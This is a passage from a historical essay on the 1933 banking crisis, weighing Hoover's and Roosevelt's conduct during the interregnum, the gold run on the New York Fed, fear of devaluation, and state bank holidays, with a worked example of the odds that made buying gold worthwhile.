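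Roosevelt answered the next day and enclosed an earlier letter, dated 20 February. He explained that he was dismayed to find that his secretary had taken it for a draft and not posted it. In the earlier letter, he agreed that the situation was grave but thought it too deep-seated for "mere statements" to stop it from spreading (Roosevelt, 1933, in *Hoover - Roosevelt Exchanges*). The underlying problem, he wrote, was that "on present values very few financial institutions" could pay off their deposits in full, and many people knew it. Bankers "with the narrower viewpoint" had urged him to make a general statement, but even they doubted that it would have much effect. Andrews quotes a further sentence in which Roosevelt doubted that anyone could now prevent a fairly general withdrawal of deposits.

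Roosevelt's word is the only evidence for the secretary's mistake. History News Network's article states that Roosevelt deliberately left the letter unanswered, but gives no evidence. The mistake is possible, although if Roosevelt had cared about the answer, he might have noticed in nine days that Hoover had not responded. In his memoirs Hoover misdated Roosevelt's reply to 23 February and complained of a six-day delay, when he had waited twelve days. The error favors Roosevelt, so it was presumably honest, but it is a reason for caution about other details that Hoover recalled some twenty years later.

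The delay probably made less difference than it seems. After Roosevelt announced on 21 February that Woodin would be his Treasury secretary, Mills asked Woodin to get a reassuring statement on the currency. Woodin told him there would not be one. Hoover therefore knew well before the answer arrived that Roosevelt would refuse, though he did not know why.

In his covering letter of 1 March, Roosevelt was inclined to agree that "a very early special session will be necessary", and he hoped to settle the date within a day or so. He also mentioned a proposal to let the Treasury deposit money directly in any bank. An early session was the only one of Hoover's suggestions that he accepted. It did not require him to announce anything about gold, taxes or borrowing, and it let him act sooner through his own majority in Congress.

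### When can a promise stop a bank run?

The solvent bank in the earlier example has $100 of deposits, $10 in cash and loans that will bring in $95 if the bank can wait. Its depositors lose money only if they all rush to withdraw. A promise that everyone believes can therefore stop the run by changing what depositors expect of each other, even though it adds nothing to the bank's assets.

Suppose the borrowers are in trouble and the loans will bring in only $75, however long the bank waits. The bank then has $85 to meet $100 of claims. If it keeps paying in full, the early depositors get all their money and the last $15 of claims are worthless. A depositor who knows this should withdraw today, even if she expects everyone else to stay calm. Persuading the others to wait only makes it easier for her to withdraw. To stop this run, someone has to put in another $15, share out the loss, or close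 the bank.

Depositors in 1933 could not tell whether their banks were solvent, which complicates both cases. If one bank in five was insolvent, it made sense to withdraw from all of them. A general assurance that banks were sound would have been false for some of them, and Roosevelt thought that people knew it. Depositors needed someone to identify which banks were sound.

According to the economist Ranjit Dighe, the review of the banks that followed the national bank holiday in March was rushed and probably flawed, but it had to convince the public that the banks that reopened were safe. On 12 March, while the review was under way, Roosevelt vouched for those banks in a radio address, and depositors brought their money back. He had dismissed "mere statements" three weeks earlier, but this one worked because the review supported it.

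The promises Hoover wanted were also about the budget and the currency rather than the banks. A pledge to keep the price of gold at $20.67 an ounce would have reassured people who were selling dollars for fear of devaluation, but not a depositor in Detroit who doubted that her bank's mortgages were good. It might even have made the loans worse. Many borrowers could not repay because the prices of crops, goods and property had fallen so far, and a promise of no inflation and higher taxes would have given them little hope that prices would rise. Hoover would have replied that prices were low because people were afraid, and would recover when confidence did.

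### How sound were the banks?

The best evidence for Roosevelt's view comes from one of Hoover's own officials, Francis Gloyd Awalt, who supervised nationally chartered banks as acting Comptroller of the Currency. *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt 1969), which he wrote in 1958, describes the collapse in Detroit that led to Michigan's bank holiday. Depositors started pulling money out of Detroit's large banks in 1930. They took about $250 million from the city's First National Bank in the two and a half years before February 1933, so most of this drain happened before Roosevelt won the election.

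The crisis became acute at the Union Guardian Trust Company, which owed its depositors $20.5 million and had already pledged assets to the RFC for a $15 million loan. Its remaining assets could secure at most another $5 million. Other companies in the same group could add assets worth $3.6 million as security, leaving a gap of $11 million to $13 million. The rescue plan depended on the Ford Motor Company, which had $7.5 million on deposit, agreeing to be repaid after the RFC. Henry Ford refused. He told the officials sent to persuade him that the crash had to come, and that it might do people good to get to work a little sooner.

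A statement from Roosevelt about the budget would not have filled that gap. But the figures show what the RFC would lend against the assets at depressed prices, which is not quite what the assets were worth. Hoover argued that the low valuations "were not true values" and that the company's future earnings would cover the deficit in time. He added in his memoirs that the Detroit banks eventually paid their depositors in full, as did institutions holding more than 98 per cent of deposits across the country. He concluded that the panic was "the most senseless and easily prevented" in history.

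The 98 per cent figure is less conclusive than Hoover thought. By the time these banks paid, the government had closed all the banks, reorganised some and put new capital into others, and prices had risen. Roosevelt had written about "present values" in February 1933. A bank that could repay its depositors in 1936 with the help of a recovery and new capital might have been unable to do so then.

Roosevelt probably overstated the problem, though, since banks with most of the country's deposits were still meeting withdrawals. Hoover put the share at more than 80 per cent on his last day in office. This figure does not prove Hoover right either, because an insolvent bank can meet withdrawals for some time by selling its best assets first.

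By the end of February Hoover was not relying entirely on his own diagnosis. On the 28th he asked the Federal Reserve Board about a federal guarantee of deposits. As he explained it in his memoirs, the government would guarantee the share of each account that the bank's assets could cover. If a bank's assets were worth 80 per cent of its deposits, its depositors would be guaranteed 80 per cent of their money. Such a scheme is needed only if some banks cannot repay in full, and Hoover thought a quick inspection could identify them.

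On 13 February, the day before Michigan's bank holiday, Hoover told an old friend, Edgar Rickard, to withdraw $10,000 in cash for emergencies, according to a review of the historian Eric Rauchway's *Winter War* excerpted by History News Network. Hoover may still have sincerely believed that the panic was senseless.

Later in February, depositors had another reason to distrust banks, which had little to do with mortgage values or Roosevelt. Andrews describes the Senate hearings at which Charles Mitchell, head of the National City Bank of New York, admitted that he had sold shares to a relative at a $2.8 million loss to avoid income tax. Mitchell's bank had also lent its officers $2.4 million to carry their shares after the 1929 crash, while making ordinary employees keep paying for theirs. Bankers blamed the senators for damaging confidence by making this public, and Hoover's proposed declarations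 would not have restored it.

Hoover had a stronger case on the currency. The Chicago banker Melvin Traylor, who had supported Roosevelt, told a Senate committee in mid-February that only a declaration against devaluation could prevent a general panic. At least one banker therefore had more confidence in a statement than Roosevelt's letter suggested. But on 25 February the Federal Reserve Board told Hoover that, as far as it knew, capital leaving the country was still "a relatively small item". Withdrawals of currency had become large, while withdrawals of gold had "increased to some extent". So the Board saw most of the trouble at that point as coming from people who wanted paper money, who had nothing to gain from a devaluation.

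### Why did Roosevelt refuse?

In his letter of 20 February and the note he sent with it, Roosevelt predicted that a statement would not work. He did not repeat what he had told Hoover in December, that he should not share responsibility without authority, though historians often extend that argument to the banking crisis. Newspaper readers already knew this constitutional argument from the published letters, and he could easily have used it again, so the reason he chose instead should be taken seriously.

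Roosevelt's refusal was consistent with what he was saying in private. On 18 February Woodin told him that all the big bankers wanted him to do something. According to the diary of Rexford Tugwell, a Columbia economist and one of his close advisers, Roosevelt replied that he "could see no reason why he should save these bankers" and that it was more important to "save the folks". Two days later he wrote to Hoover about bankers with a narrow viewpoint. He seems to have thought the request for reassurance came from the banks, and to have doubted that reassurance would do much for their customers.

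Roosevelt also refused because he was thinking about leaving the gold standard, or at least did not want to rule it out, but he could not say so in a letter to Hoover. In his 1939 memoir, Moley wrote that Hoover had invited Roosevelt to make "a promise that could not honestly be made", because a temporary halt to gold payments already seemed inevitable. The journalist Ernest Lindley, who followed Roosevelt closely, thought Roosevelt had at least a "mental reservation" about gold but could not hint at it without setting off the catastrophe everyone wanted to avoid.

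Both men wrote after Roosevelt had taken the country off the gold standard, and may have credited him with more foresight than he had. But the subject was apparently already sensitive in February. James Warburg, a young banker whom Moley had recruited as an adviser, wanted to ask Roosevelt about the gold standard when they met on 20 February, and someone had warned him beforehand that the question would be embarrassing.

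Roosevelt did not even promise Hoover a balanced budget, though he intended to balance it and had already told voters he would, partly because a declaration that covered the budget but not the currency would have drawn attention to the omission. Carter Glass had just turned down the post of Treasury secretary, amid reports that he was unhappy about Roosevelt's plans for the currency, so people were already looking for signs of those plans. Roosevelt could have lied about his intentions, or revealed them and perhaps made the run on gold worse. He said nothing, and some people took his silence as a sign that devaluation was coming.

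In *Winter War*, Rauchway goes further in Roosevelt's defence, arguing that Roosevelt had laid out coherent and far-reaching plans for the New Deal before he took office, and that Hoover was already its first comprehensive critic. If so, Roosevelt was protecting his programme from a defeated opponent who wanted to stop it. Hoover's letter to Reed strongly supports this reading, because in it he described his request in almost those terms.

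This explanation works less well for the banks, where Roosevelt had very little worked out. When Moley and Woodin discussed the gold withdrawals on 24 February, they had two ideas, an embargo on gold and some kind of tax on people who hoarded it. Warburg later attributed the refusal to this uncertainty, saying Roosevelt was unwilling to commit himself to particular methods "in a situation that was changing so rapidly".

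Hoover came to believe that Roosevelt had let the banks collapse so that Hoover would take the blame. His main evidence was a secondhand account from the industrialist James Rand, who telephoned him about ten days before the inauguration. Rand reported that Tugwell had told him over lunch that Roosevelt's circle was fully aware of the banking situation and expected a collapse within days, which would "place the responsibility in the lap of President Hoover". Hoover wrote to Rand to confirm the message because, as he explained in his memoirs, he "wanted it in the record".

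Hoover's letter to Rand dates from the time, but it gives only Hoover's version of Rand's account of Tugwell's remark. Even if the letter is accurate, Tugwell was predicting who would get the blame, which any observer could have done. He did not say that Roosevelt had refused to act for that reason.

The remark has also changed in the retelling. According to *The Banking Crisis*, an audio guide on Hoover, the adviser thought Roosevelt should do nothing that would spare Hoover the responsibility and the blame, which turns a prediction into advice. In the guide, Hoover also learns of the remark after the inauguration, but by his own account he had answered Rand before then.

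Moley's later account is weaker evidence of Roosevelt's motives than it appears. Some years after the crisis, Hoover asked him why Roosevelt had not cooperated. Moley replied that Roosevelt either "did not realize how serious the situation was" or preferred to let conditions deteriorate and take the credit for the rescue. The History News Network article treats the second explanation as more likely. But Moley had fallen out with Roosevelt by the time he wrote this, and he claimed only that Roosevelt's actions "would conform to" such a motive. Those actions also fit Moley's 1939 explanation that Roosevelt could not honestly make the promise. It is also hard to believe that Roosevelt did not see the danger, since he had written that the fire was bound to spread.

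The same article cites Roosevelt's belief that "the goad of fear and suffering" helped his "progressive purpose". He used these phrases in his second inaugural address, in January 1937, to explain why reform had been easier in hard times than it would be in a recovery. He was looking back on his first term, so the phrases are weak evidence of his intentions in February 1933.

John T. Flynn, a journalist who had backed Roosevelt in 1932 and turned bitterly against him, wrote in 1948 that Roosevelt "wanted a complete crash", but Andrews cites no evidence from the time for this. Warburg once recalled an impression that Roosevelt's people wanted the slump to reach its worst before the inauguration, so that Roosevelt would "come in on the turn". Warburg was closer to the decision than Flynn, but this was only an impression, and his other explanation was more charitable. If Roosevelt had been planning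 to arrive as the rescuer, he would also have been wise to prepare a rescue, and he was badly behind in doing so.

The documents from February and March suggest that Roosevelt refused because he doubted a statement would work and wanted to keep his policy options open. The claim that he deliberately let the banks collapse depends on hearsay and later accounts. Advisers who disliked Hoover may well have enjoyed the prospect of his getting the blame, but that isn't evidence of what Roosevelt would have done if he had thought a statement would work.

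Roosevelt's refusal on the RFC loans is the hardest to defend. In January the House had ordered publication of the loans the agency had made in its first five months, which let newspapers print thousands of borrowers' names at once. The agency sent Hoover a list of 62 banks, with $70 million in deposits, that it believed had closed because the publicity started runs. By the end of February its officials put the total at $200 million.

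These figures rest on guesses about why people withdrew their money. Andrews quotes a 1934 study of closed banks by Cyril Upham and Edwin Lemke, who were sceptical of the theory. They pointed out that borrowers' names were first published in August 1932, and that fewer banks failed that September than in any month since March. But they were describing the earlier lists, which came out when the public was much calmer.

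On 18 February Joseph Robinson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, introduced a bill to stop the publication of the names of banks that were borrowing. According to Hoover, Robinson told him a few days later that Roosevelt thought "everything should be public", and the bill died. Agreeing in February would not have interfered with the New Deal or required any promise about gold. Roosevelt may have believed that depositors had a right to this information, but if so he changed his mind quickly, since he ended the publication himself soon after he took office.

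## Did doubt about Roosevelt's plans cause the run on gold?

Fear of what Roosevelt would do after 4 March explains dollar holders' demand for gold much better than it explains the runs on Detroit's banks, for which it is a weak explanation. Economists have been able to test the link to gold.

### Why Hoover could not remove the doubt

Anyone who thought Roosevelt might devalue had to buy gold beforehand, while the government was still selling it at $20.67 an ounce. Few people expected Hoover to change the price, and this confidence contributed to the run because buyers could count on the old price until the last business day before he left office.

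A promise from Hoover to keep the price of gold fixed was no help, because it covered only the weeks up to 4 March, which nobody was worried about. The economist Scott Sumner argues in *What should FDR have done during the interregnum?* (The Money Illusion, 2010) that Hoover could have stopped the hoarding only by devaluing the dollar himself or by getting Roosevelt to promise not to devalue it. Hoover firmly opposed devaluation, so he asked Roosevelt for a pledge on the currency. He could also have stopped paying out gold, but that would have confirmed the fear that made people ask for it.

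Sumner thinks Roosevelt could have promised to keep the gold price, announced that he would raise it, or avoided the question. An announcement would have brought the devaluation forward, because everyone would have tried to buy gold at once and Hoover could not have held the price. Sumner thinks this would have been best for the economy but was politically impossible, so Roosevelt should have promised to keep the price even if he did not mean it. He thinks avoiding the question did the most harm because uncertainty about the price led people to hoard gold and run on banks. One of his readers doubted that such a promise would have reduced uncertainty in the markets. Sumner accepted that people might not have believed the promise, but thought Roosevelt should have tried.

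Sumner approves of Roosevelt's eventual devaluation. His complaint is about the months beforehand, because the expectation of a policy can do damage even if the policy helps once adopted. Judgments of the New Deal's later record therefore don't settle what happened in February. One such judgment is *False Dawn* (2025), in which the monetary economist George Selgin concludes, according to Sumner's review, that some of Roosevelt's policies aided the recovery and others held it back.

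### What was a small chance of devaluation worth?

At the end of January 1934 Roosevelt's government fixed the price of gold at $35 an ounce, up 69 per cent from $20.67. This cut the dollar's gold content by 41 per cent. Nobody knew the new price in February 1933, but it shows how much profit was available from buying gold then.

Suppose a saver has $1,000 three weeks before the inauguration, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Roosevelt will devalue by this much as soon as he takes office. Her money buys 48.4 ounces of gold. If the devaluation comes, the gold is worth $1,693. If it doesn't, she sells the gold back for $1,000. On average she ends up with

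0.1 × $1,693 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $1,069,

which is a gain of 6.9 per cent in three weeks. She also risks very little, because nobody expected the price of gold to fall.

If she leaves the money on deposit, she earns interest. On 3 March the New York Fed raised its discount rate, the rate it charged banks for loans, to 3.5 per cent a year, according to a passage quoted in the comments on Eric (2015), in *Roosevelt's money policy, 1933-1934*. Even if the saver could earn that much, three weeks' interest on $1,000 would be about $2, or 0.2 per cent. If *p* is the chance of devaluation, switching to gold is better on average when

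*p* × 0.693 > 0.002, so *p* > 0.3 per cent.

A chance of about one in 340 is enough. If her deposit pays only 0.5 per cent a year, one in 2,400 is enough.

By the same arithmetic, the Federal Reserve's usual defence, raising interest rates, was hopeless. To make a deposit as attractive as gold to someone who saw a 10 per cent chance of devaluation, a bank would have had to pay 6.9 per cent for three weeks, or about 120 per cent a year.

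Less favourable assumptions raise the threshold, but it stays low. Britain had left the gold standard in 1931, and by early February 1933 the pound was about 30 per cent below its old value against the dollar, according to Edwards (2015, *Academics as Economic Advisers*). A saver could reasonably have guessed that the dollar would fall by as much. That would have raised the price of gold by 43 per cent, so she should switch to gold if the chance of such a fall is above 0.5 per cent. If buying, storing and insuring the gold costs her 1 per cent of its value, the threshold in the original example rises to 1.7 per cent.

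In practice many Americans who bought gold made no profit. On 5 April Roosevelt ordered them to surrender it, two weeks before he let the dollar fall. He also arrived at the $35 gold price in stages. In *The London Monetary and Economic Conference of 1933*, Edwards (2017) reports that in late May Roosevelt spoke of wanting commodity prices to reflect a "75¢ dollar". If he meant the dollar's gold content, that implies a gold price of only $27.56. In the autumn the government began buying gold at prices that Roosevelt set each day, and he reached $35 at the end of that programme.

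### How much gold did New York lose?

The main case for blaming fear of devaluation comes from Barrie Wigmore's *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?* (1987). Earlier historians had relied on weekly figures for the whole Federal Reserve System, which lost $571 million of gold, or 18 per cent, between 1 February and 8 March. That loss was serious but hardly fatal. Wigmore used daily figures from the New York Fed's archives, which showed much worse losses.

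| Date in 1933 | New York Fed's gold reserves ($ million) | Earmarked gold ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 965 | 97 |
| 1 March | 711 | 298 |
| 4 March | 381 | 391 |
| 7 March | 417 | 391 |
| 8 March | 698 | not available |
| 11 March | 725 | 391 |
| 31 March | 891 | 371 |

The New York Fed lost $584 million, or 61 per cent of its gold, between 1 February and the close of business on 3 March (the row for 4 March). More than half of this, $330 million, went after 1 March. Foreigners still had over $600 million on deposit in New York City's banks, more than all the gold the New York Fed had left. The other Reserve Banks had gold to spare but would not share it until the Federal Reserve Board forced five of them to on 7 March.

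Gold that the New York Fed kept in its vaults for foreign owners, chiefly central banks, is called earmarked gold. It rose by $294 million, equal to half of the bank's loss. The rise equaled nearly four-fifths of the loss in February but less than a third in the first days of March. These shares are rough, since some of the gold may have come from a separate account that the bank held jointly with the Treasury. Still, they suggest that foreign central banks did much of the early buying and that others joined in at the end.

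Some of the last-minute loss may not have been a run on the dollar. When a bank in Kansas withdrew its balance from a bank in New York, gold could move from one Reserve Bank to another without anyone doubting the dollar. Five Reserve Banks, including Kansas City and Dallas, gained gold between 15 February and 8 March. Wigmore does not separate these transfers from sales to people who wanted the gold itself, so the 61 per cent probably overstates the fear of devaluation.

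The foreign exchange markets are better evidence, because people who sell dollars for francs are worried about the dollar rather than a particular bank. The pound rose from $3.28 in December to $3.47 on 3 March. The Bank of England estimated that speculators had sold $150 million outright, in addition to sales connected with trade and loans. J. P. Morgan's Paris house reported that most people thought it "merely a matter of time" before the dollar left gold. On 3 March the Guaranty Trust, a New York bank that had been buying dollars in Paris, stopped because it could no longer handle the volume, and the market for dollars there collapsed.

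The public withdrew about $1.8 billion in currency, much more than the $571 million lost in gold. By the formula given earlier, the gold loss reduced free gold by the full $571 million, while the currency withdrawn would have reduced it by $720 million if all of it had been Federal Reserve notes. Some of it was not, so the actual reduction was smaller, but for the system as a whole the demand for paper money was probably about as great a strain as the demand for gold.

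Wigmore nonetheless argues that the New York Fed ran out of gold. He cites internal memos of 6 March that put the amount of currency it could still issue at $9 billion. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 40 per cent rule, under which $381 million of gold would support less than $1 billion of notes. It presumably depended on the government relaxing the rule or authorising a different kind of note. Although Wigmore is right that the bank could print money but not gold, it was short of both under the law as it stood on 3 March.

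The condition of the big New York commercial banks gives him a stronger argument. They held $5.7 billion in assets that they could quickly sell or borrow against, nearly enough to cover their $5.8 billion in demand deposits and borrowings from the Federal Reserve. On 3 March they told Governor Lehman that they did not want a holiday and preferred to "stay open and take their beating". They joined the request for a holiday only because the New York Fed needed one. New York's closure therefore cannot be explained simply by frightened depositors bringing down weak banks.

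### What could people tell about Roosevelt's intentions?

People could tell that Roosevelt was considering devaluation, but little more. On 18 December he held a meeting in Albany to discuss it. In January he told an emissary of the publisher William Randolph Hearst that if prices kept falling, he might turn to silver or to "decreasing the amount of gold in the dollar", but that he had not decided. That month the Senate voted down a devaluation amendment by 56 to 18, after what the *New York Times* called its most serious debate in a long time. On 31 January Henry Wallace, Roosevelt's choice for secretary of agriculture, said that "the smart thing to do" would be to go further off gold than England had.

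Critics of devaluation also spread the alarm. George Harrison of the New York Fed issued a statement the same day warning that devaluation would cause serious dislocation, and Edwards thinks this added to the unease. In February Hoover, his Treasury under-secretary and several leading bankers made speeches against devaluation. By 1 March London's *Financial Times* was running headlines about the rumours.

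The most telling signal came from Senator Carter Glass, to whom Roosevelt had offered the Treasury. Glass, known for his orthodox views on money, wanted a commitment that Roosevelt would not devalue, and Harrison acted as his intermediary. According to Harrison's memos of 17 and 19 February, which Wigmore found among his papers, William Woodin told Harrison bluntly that Roosevelt would not give one. Woodin then spoke to Roosevelt and reported that Glass could not make such a commitment himself as Treasury secretary either. Glass declined the post on 19 February.

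Senator Carter Glass declined to become Treasury secretary because Roosevelt would not assure him in private that he stood for sound money. Glass had spent the last week of the campaign giving voters that same assurance. The public explanation for his refusal was different, but Wigmore says insiders knew the real one. George Harrison certainly did, and he ran the New York Fed, which would have to pay out the gold.

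Wigmore concludes that Roosevelt was publicly sympathetic to devaluation. He also describes George Warren as an influential confidant of Roosevelt. Warren was a Cornell professor who wanted to raise farm prices by raising the price of gold. Edwards, an economist who went through the diaries, letters and memos of Roosevelt's advisers, disagrees. He finds that Warren met Roosevelt only twice before July 1933, both times in a large group, and that Roosevelt was "ambivalent and noncommittal" about gold until inauguration day.

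Much of Edwards's evidence dates from the time. Just before the election Adolf Berle, one of Roosevelt's closest advisers, recorded in his diary that Roosevelt did not want to commit himself to gold. Roosevelt had told him, "I haven't the faintest idea whether we will be on the gold standard" on 4 March. In a speech on 4 November Roosevelt endorsed "sound money" without promising to keep the gold standard. Edwards reads this as honest indecision, though some people thought it cunning. In a memo of 26 January Berle was still warning Roosevelt that inflating the currency could end in panic. Raymond Moley, who saw Roosevelt nearly every day, recalled that "no one knew where the President-elect stood".

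Eric Rauchway disputes the view that Roosevelt was drifting. In his post on Roosevelt's money policy, he argues that Roosevelt left gold with the bank holiday and never meant to go back. He thinks historians have missed this because they trusted the memoirs of advisers who resigned over the policy. That is a fair warning about Moley, but it does not apply to Berle's diary. Rauchway's evidence in the post begins on 5 March, when Roosevelt was already in office, so Roosevelt may well have been undecided in February and consistent from March onwards.

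The run on gold did not require Roosevelt to have a plan to devalue. Edwards's finding that he had none is sometimes taken as a reply to Wigmore, since Roosevelt could not have leaked a plan he did not have. But a saver needed only to believe that the chance of devaluation was above 1 or 2 per cent, and nobody who had heard Wallace, or heard about Glass, could sensibly put it lower. Roosevelt's indecision also made the doubt harder to end. If he had secretly decided to keep gold at $20.67, he could have ended it by saying so.

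### Did the panic start in Michigan?

Butkiewicz's study of daily exchange rates, *The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the gold standard, and the banking panic* (1999), found that the dollar rose against the French franc after Roosevelt's election and stayed strong until Michigan closed its banks on 14 February. If fear of Roosevelt had been enough to start a run on the dollar, it should have weakened after he won. Political news and local bank trouble caused a few brief dips, but the dollar fell sharply only after the Michigan closure and the string of state bank holidays that followed. Butkiewicz concludes that the Michigan closure started the panic and that the run on the dollar was one of its results.

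This is the best evidence against Wigmore, and it refutes the idea that fear of Roosevelt had been driving markets since November. It is less decisive about late February, because Glass declined the Treasury five days after Michigan closed its banks, so the worst news about the banks and the dollar arrived in the same week. The two also reinforced each other. Butkiewicz suggests that the bank holidays reminded people of the European banking crises of 1931, which had driven one country after another off gold. Foreigners who saw American banks closing therefore had a new reason to ask what the next president would do about the dollar.

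Butkiewicz also tested the theory that publishing the names of RFC borrowers caused the crisis. He compared each state's bank suspensions with the share of its banks that newspapers had named, after allowing for the fall in farm income and for earlier failures. Publication increased suspensions, but the effect was small relative to the number of banks named. Earlier researchers, whom he cites, had matched the lists against the banks that closed and found 264 closures over a year to which publicity may have contributed. That was a real harm, but too small to explain a national collapse in a country with more than 18,000 banks.

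The condition of the banks mattered more. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search historical newspapers and built a database of 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Depositors sometimes ran on strong banks, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but strong banks usually survived. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 per cent of those that suffered a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom did. Of 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on false rumours or confusion, only 11 per cent ended in failure.

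This evidence suggests that alarm about Roosevelt could have led people to withdraw money from sound and unsound banks alike, but that mostly the unsound ones would have failed as a result. Many banks were unsound. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2025), in *Fighting "Fear Itself"*, count nearly 4,000 banks, more than a fifth of the total, that either never reopened after the national holiday or had to reorganise before they could. Falling farm and property prices had been reducing the value of their assets for three years. However, state governors in 1933 closed strong banks along with weak ones, so the weakness of some banks cannot by itself explain why nearly all of them had shut by 4 March.

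In an essay for the Cato Institute, Selgin argues that state bank closures spread the panic, an explanation that doesn't depend on bad banks or hysterical depositors. He draws on the historian Robert Lynn Fuller, who found that the public stayed mostly calm just after Michigan closed its banks. Bankers and state politicians panicked first. Tennessee and Maryland declared holidays, and 17 other states let banks limit withdrawals. Each closure locked up money that banks in other states kept there, so those banks scrambled for cash and pressed their own governors for protection. Depositors then began to worry that their banks would be next. According to Selgin, the crowd that gathered at the Howard Savings Institution in Newark, New Jersey, on 2 March thought the governor was about to close the bank, not that it was broke.

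Fear of a state bank holiday, like fear of a devaluation, makes people rush to act before a government does. But it has no connection with the presidential transition, and it can explain much of the $1.8 billion in currency withdrawals, because paper money is enough to protect people against a bank closing.

Selgin puts this fear alongside the fear of devaluation, and he is probably right that the two are hard to separate. He notes that the economists Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason, in a study of Depression bank failures, found that the crisis beginning in January 1933 was the only one in which a nationwide panic seemed to matter much. They allowed that what looked like panic in their model might have been fear of devaluation. Elsewhere Selgin (2021) went further and called the 1933 run "not so much a banking panic" as a response to growing fears of devaluation. That fits the gold figures,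 but it gives too little weight to the account of Newark in his own essay.

### Why did people bring the gold back?

Rauchway (2024), in *Panic and confidence*, argues against Wigmore that if people had withdrawn gold because they feared devaluation, they would have kept it as devaluation came closer. Instead, he notes, the New York Fed's gold rebounded as soon as Roosevelt took office, and rose fastest before his radio address of 12 March. Yet on 8 March Roosevelt had told reporters that the country was moving to a "managed currency", and that this ought to be permanent. Rauchway infers that people had lacked confidence in the government, and that Roosevelt restored it while pursuing the devaluation they supposedly feared.

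Depositors had little to do with the rebound in the New York Reserve Bank's reserves. They rose by $344 million between 4 and 11 March, but $245 million of that was gold that the Federal Reserve Board made other Reserve Banks hand over on the 7th. The biggest jump in Rauchway's chart, from $417 million to $698 million, came on 8 March, the day after this transfer.

People did return a lot of gold in March, though. Crooked Timber's *definitely finally actually not mistakably off the gold standard* (2015) reports that gold coin in circulation fell from $284 million at the end of February to $80 million at the end of March, before Roosevelt ordered anyone to surrender it. The post treats this as a free choice by people who now trusted paper money.

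Selgin doubts that it was so free. On 8 March the Federal Reserve Board announced that it had lists of people who had recently withdrawn gold, and that it would give their names to the press unless they returned it. Queues formed the next day. Selgin reports that $200 million in coin and bullion came back that Friday alone. If that is right, much of the month's return took place within two days of the threat. (Little of it can have gone to New York, where reserves rose by only $27 million between 8 and 11 March.)

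Most people did not know what Roosevelt had said about a managed currency, because he was speaking off the record and refused when a reporter asked to print the word "managed". In public, Woodin had said on 6 March that it was "ridiculous and misleading" to claim the country had left the gold standard. People who believed him had no reason to expect a devaluation, and the rest still had to weigh the possible profit from one against seeing their names in the newspaper.

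Foreign central banks provide a better test of whether holders of gold doubted the dollar, since the Board could not shame them into giving it up. Their earmarked gold in New York had grown by $294 million during the crisis, and by 31 March it had fallen by only $20 million. They may have kept the gold partly because the new controls would have made it hard to get again, but they would have cared about that only if they were worried about the dollar.

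Rauchway's objection still has some force for American hoarders. A family that distrusted its bank might have taken gold coins simply because no bank could lose them, and would have been content to swap them for paper once the banks looked safe. Americans gave up their gold quickly, which suggests that many had distrusted the banks more than the dollar. The objection does not hold for foreign holders, who caused much of the gold loss in February.

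### How much of the timing does the transition explain?

A run on the dollar could happen without a transfer of power. According to *Runs on the Dollar*, a chapter of a book on the banking crisis, the United States lost $700 million of gold in the two months after Britain left the gold standard in September 1931. That is more than it lost in early 1933. But in October 1931 Hoover had sixteen months left in office, so his commitment to the gold standard covered any period that mattered to speculators, and the country got through the run without closing its banks. In February 1933 the same commitment covered less than three weeks because he was about to leave office.

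The inauguration also gave people a deadline. Anyone who expected a devaluation only after 4 March had little reason to buy gold in December, because they could earn interest until just before the inauguration and then switch, provided their bank was still open. That would explain why the dollar stayed strong through a winter of rumours, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with Wigmore's account. It would also explain why New York lost more gold in the first three days of March than in the whole of February, though more states were also declaring bank holidays that week, so the deadline cannot be the whole explanation.

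The transition contributed to the crisis mainly by turning a spreading series of state bank closures into a gold emergency in New York on Friday 3 March, the last business day of Hoover's term. Doubt about Roosevelt did not weaken the banks or close Michigan's, and it probably accounts for less than half of the currency people withdrew. Had Hoover won in November, Detroit's banks would still have been short of money and the closures would probably still have spread from state to state. Holders of dollars would have been nervous, as they were in 1931, but they would have had no particular reason to get out by 3 March. The New York Fed might then have had weeks rather than hours to find more gold.

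## Why did no president close the banks before 4 March?

By midnight on Thursday 2 March, the Federal Reserve Board had agreed unanimously that the country's banks should close, and Hoover's lawyers were drafting a proclamation to close them. His attorney general thought a wartime law gave Hoover enough authority to sign it, but would not advise him to do so without the incoming administration's approval, which Roosevelt did not give. The two sides had much the same argument on Friday, and Hoover left office on Saturday without signing a proclamation.

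### What had the Board advised before 2 March?

Selgin's Cato Institute essay dates officials' first discussion of using the Trading with the Enemy Act to restrict gold payments to January 1932, more than a year before Roosevelt's inauguration. Todd (1994) writes in *The Federal Reserve Board Before Marriner Eccles (1931-1934)*, relying on a biography of Eugene Meyer, that the Board had its general counsel, Walter Wyatt, draft an order for a national bank holiday sometime in the winter of 1932–33. In this account, Meyer and the Board grew frustrated because Hoover wanted only to limit withdrawals.

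On 22 February Hoover asked the Federal Reserve Board whether it wanted any new measures or legal powers. The Board replied on the 25th that it had nothing specific to propose, and that some remedies might "bring even greater disturbance". Hoover asked again on the 28th and listed three possibilities: the government could guarantee deposits, the banks in each affected city could jointly issue certificates to use in place of cash, or Washington could let the states go on improvising. The Board rejected the guarantee and the certificates and said it knew of no further measure it would be justified in urging. Hoover printed this reply in his memoirs and dated it 2 March.

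For weeks Meyer may well have privately favoured a bank holiday, but Hoover could not have learned this from the Board's formal advice. If his date is right, the Board told him it had nothing to recommend and, that same day, decided to recommend closing every bank.

Meanwhile, Hoover was trying to win Roosevelt's support for controls on withdrawals. On 1 March he told Mills to offer Roosevelt's side full cooperation in any sensible plan. According to Myers and Newton's documentary history, Mills conferred with William Woodin in New York and telephoned Hoover that evening to report that Woodin had again said his "instructions" were not to agree to anything.

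### Thursday night

Hoover's letter asking about the wartime act reached Meyer's office during the dinner hour. Hoover wanted a draft proclamation to issue before the banks opened on Friday if the Board favoured limiting the use of cash. The minutes of the Federal Reserve Board (1933) show that the members put off replying. They discussed Hoover's outline of a deposit guarantee, then considered closing the banks altogether.

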